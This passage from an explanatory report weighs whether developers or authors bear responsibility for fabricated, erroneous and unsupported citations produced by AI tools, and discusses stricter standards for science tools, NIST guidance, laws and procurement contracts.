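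Supporters of developer responsibility argue that only the developer can measure the tool's fabrication rate on a large sample or change how it writes references, and that one improvement protects every user. If scientists request a million lists of 40 references a year, looking up every reference at a minute each would take them about 667,000 hours. A developer could automate the same lookups with a small fraction of that labor.

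The near miss that Maxim Topaz described to 林 showed that individual care also has limits. Neralla and colleagues conclude that machine-generated references are too numerous and plausible for human scrutiny alone to keep up. Some of the harm also falls on people who never used the tool, such as reviewers and later readers.

Solaiman cites a survey in which about half of language technology researchers thought that professionals should be responsible for the misuse of systems they release. The case for responsibility is stronger when a tool produces false references, because asking a citation tool for citations is not misuse.

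The dispute is easier to settle if each kind of error is considered separately. Developers should take most of the responsibility for fabricated and erroneous references from their tools, because database lookups can prevent most of them. Authors should take more of the responsibility for unsupported citations, because checking these requires someone to read the source and understand the argument. In the *PNAS* case, both the tool's developer and the authors were at fault.

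Both the author and the developer can be held responsible for a fabricated citation. A journal can retract the paper while the company fixes its tool and informs other users. Xu and colleagues likewise assign duties to researchers, publishers and developers, and argue that none of them can solve the problem alone.

### Whether science tools need a stricter standard

A fabricated reference in a scientific paper can stay in the record for years and mislead people who never used the tool. Companies also sell science tools partly on the quality of their sources, so users have good reason to rely on them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* argues more generally that the penalty for an error should depend on its consequences. An invented meaning for an acronym, for example, does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

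The argument against holding only specialist products to a strict standard is that scientists also use general chatbots, such as Microsoft Copilot, the tool in the *PNAS* case. A company could also avoid the standard by not calling its product scientific. Small developers of specialist tools would pay for tests while the large chatbots that students use went untested. Scientists are also better able than the general public to spot a bad reference, at least in their own field.

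Nobody knows what share of the fabricated references in published papers came from each type of tool, so the evidence cannot settle this. A sensible compromise is to base the minimum standard on what a product does. Any product that writes a reference list should look up the entries and mark those with no record. Products sold for scientific or medical work should also publish separate rates for the three errors and test whether the cited sources support the claims, because their developers have promised more.

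Release standards may also depend on company size. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Ng argues that it is reasonable to hold big companies to a higher standard because they have the resources to make a new product widely known and used. A student's free program with a few hundred users could meet the minimum standard with an existing checker, while a company with millions of users can afford an annual audit.

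### Laws and voluntary frameworks

At least one government framework covers citations explicitly. NIST tells organisations to "review and verify sources and citations" in a generative system's output, before deployment and during later monitoring. It lists this under "confabulation", its term for false content that a system presents confidently.

The NIST guidance is voluntary, and it is one line among hundreds of suggested actions. It does not set an acceptable fabrication rate or distinguish between fabricated, erroneous and unsupported citations. A company could check 20 references, find three invented ones, release the product anyway and still have followed the guidance. The guidance does, however, provide a recognised basis for asking developers what they checked.

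General laws on misleading advertising, defective products or breach of contract could apply if a company sold a tool by promising reliable citations, even if those laws do not mention references. The outcome would depend on the country, what the company promised and whether the false reference caused a legally recognised loss. In 2023, Solaiman described accountability for harm from AI systems as unclear.

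Universities, hospitals and publishers can set standards for these tools in their purchasing contracts, without waiting for a court ruling or a new law. NIST suggests that buyers' contracts assign liability clearly, require notice of serious incidents and let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes. A library consortium could add a maximum rate of fabricated citations, the method and sample size for measuring it, and a right to stop paying if the tool exceeds the maximum.
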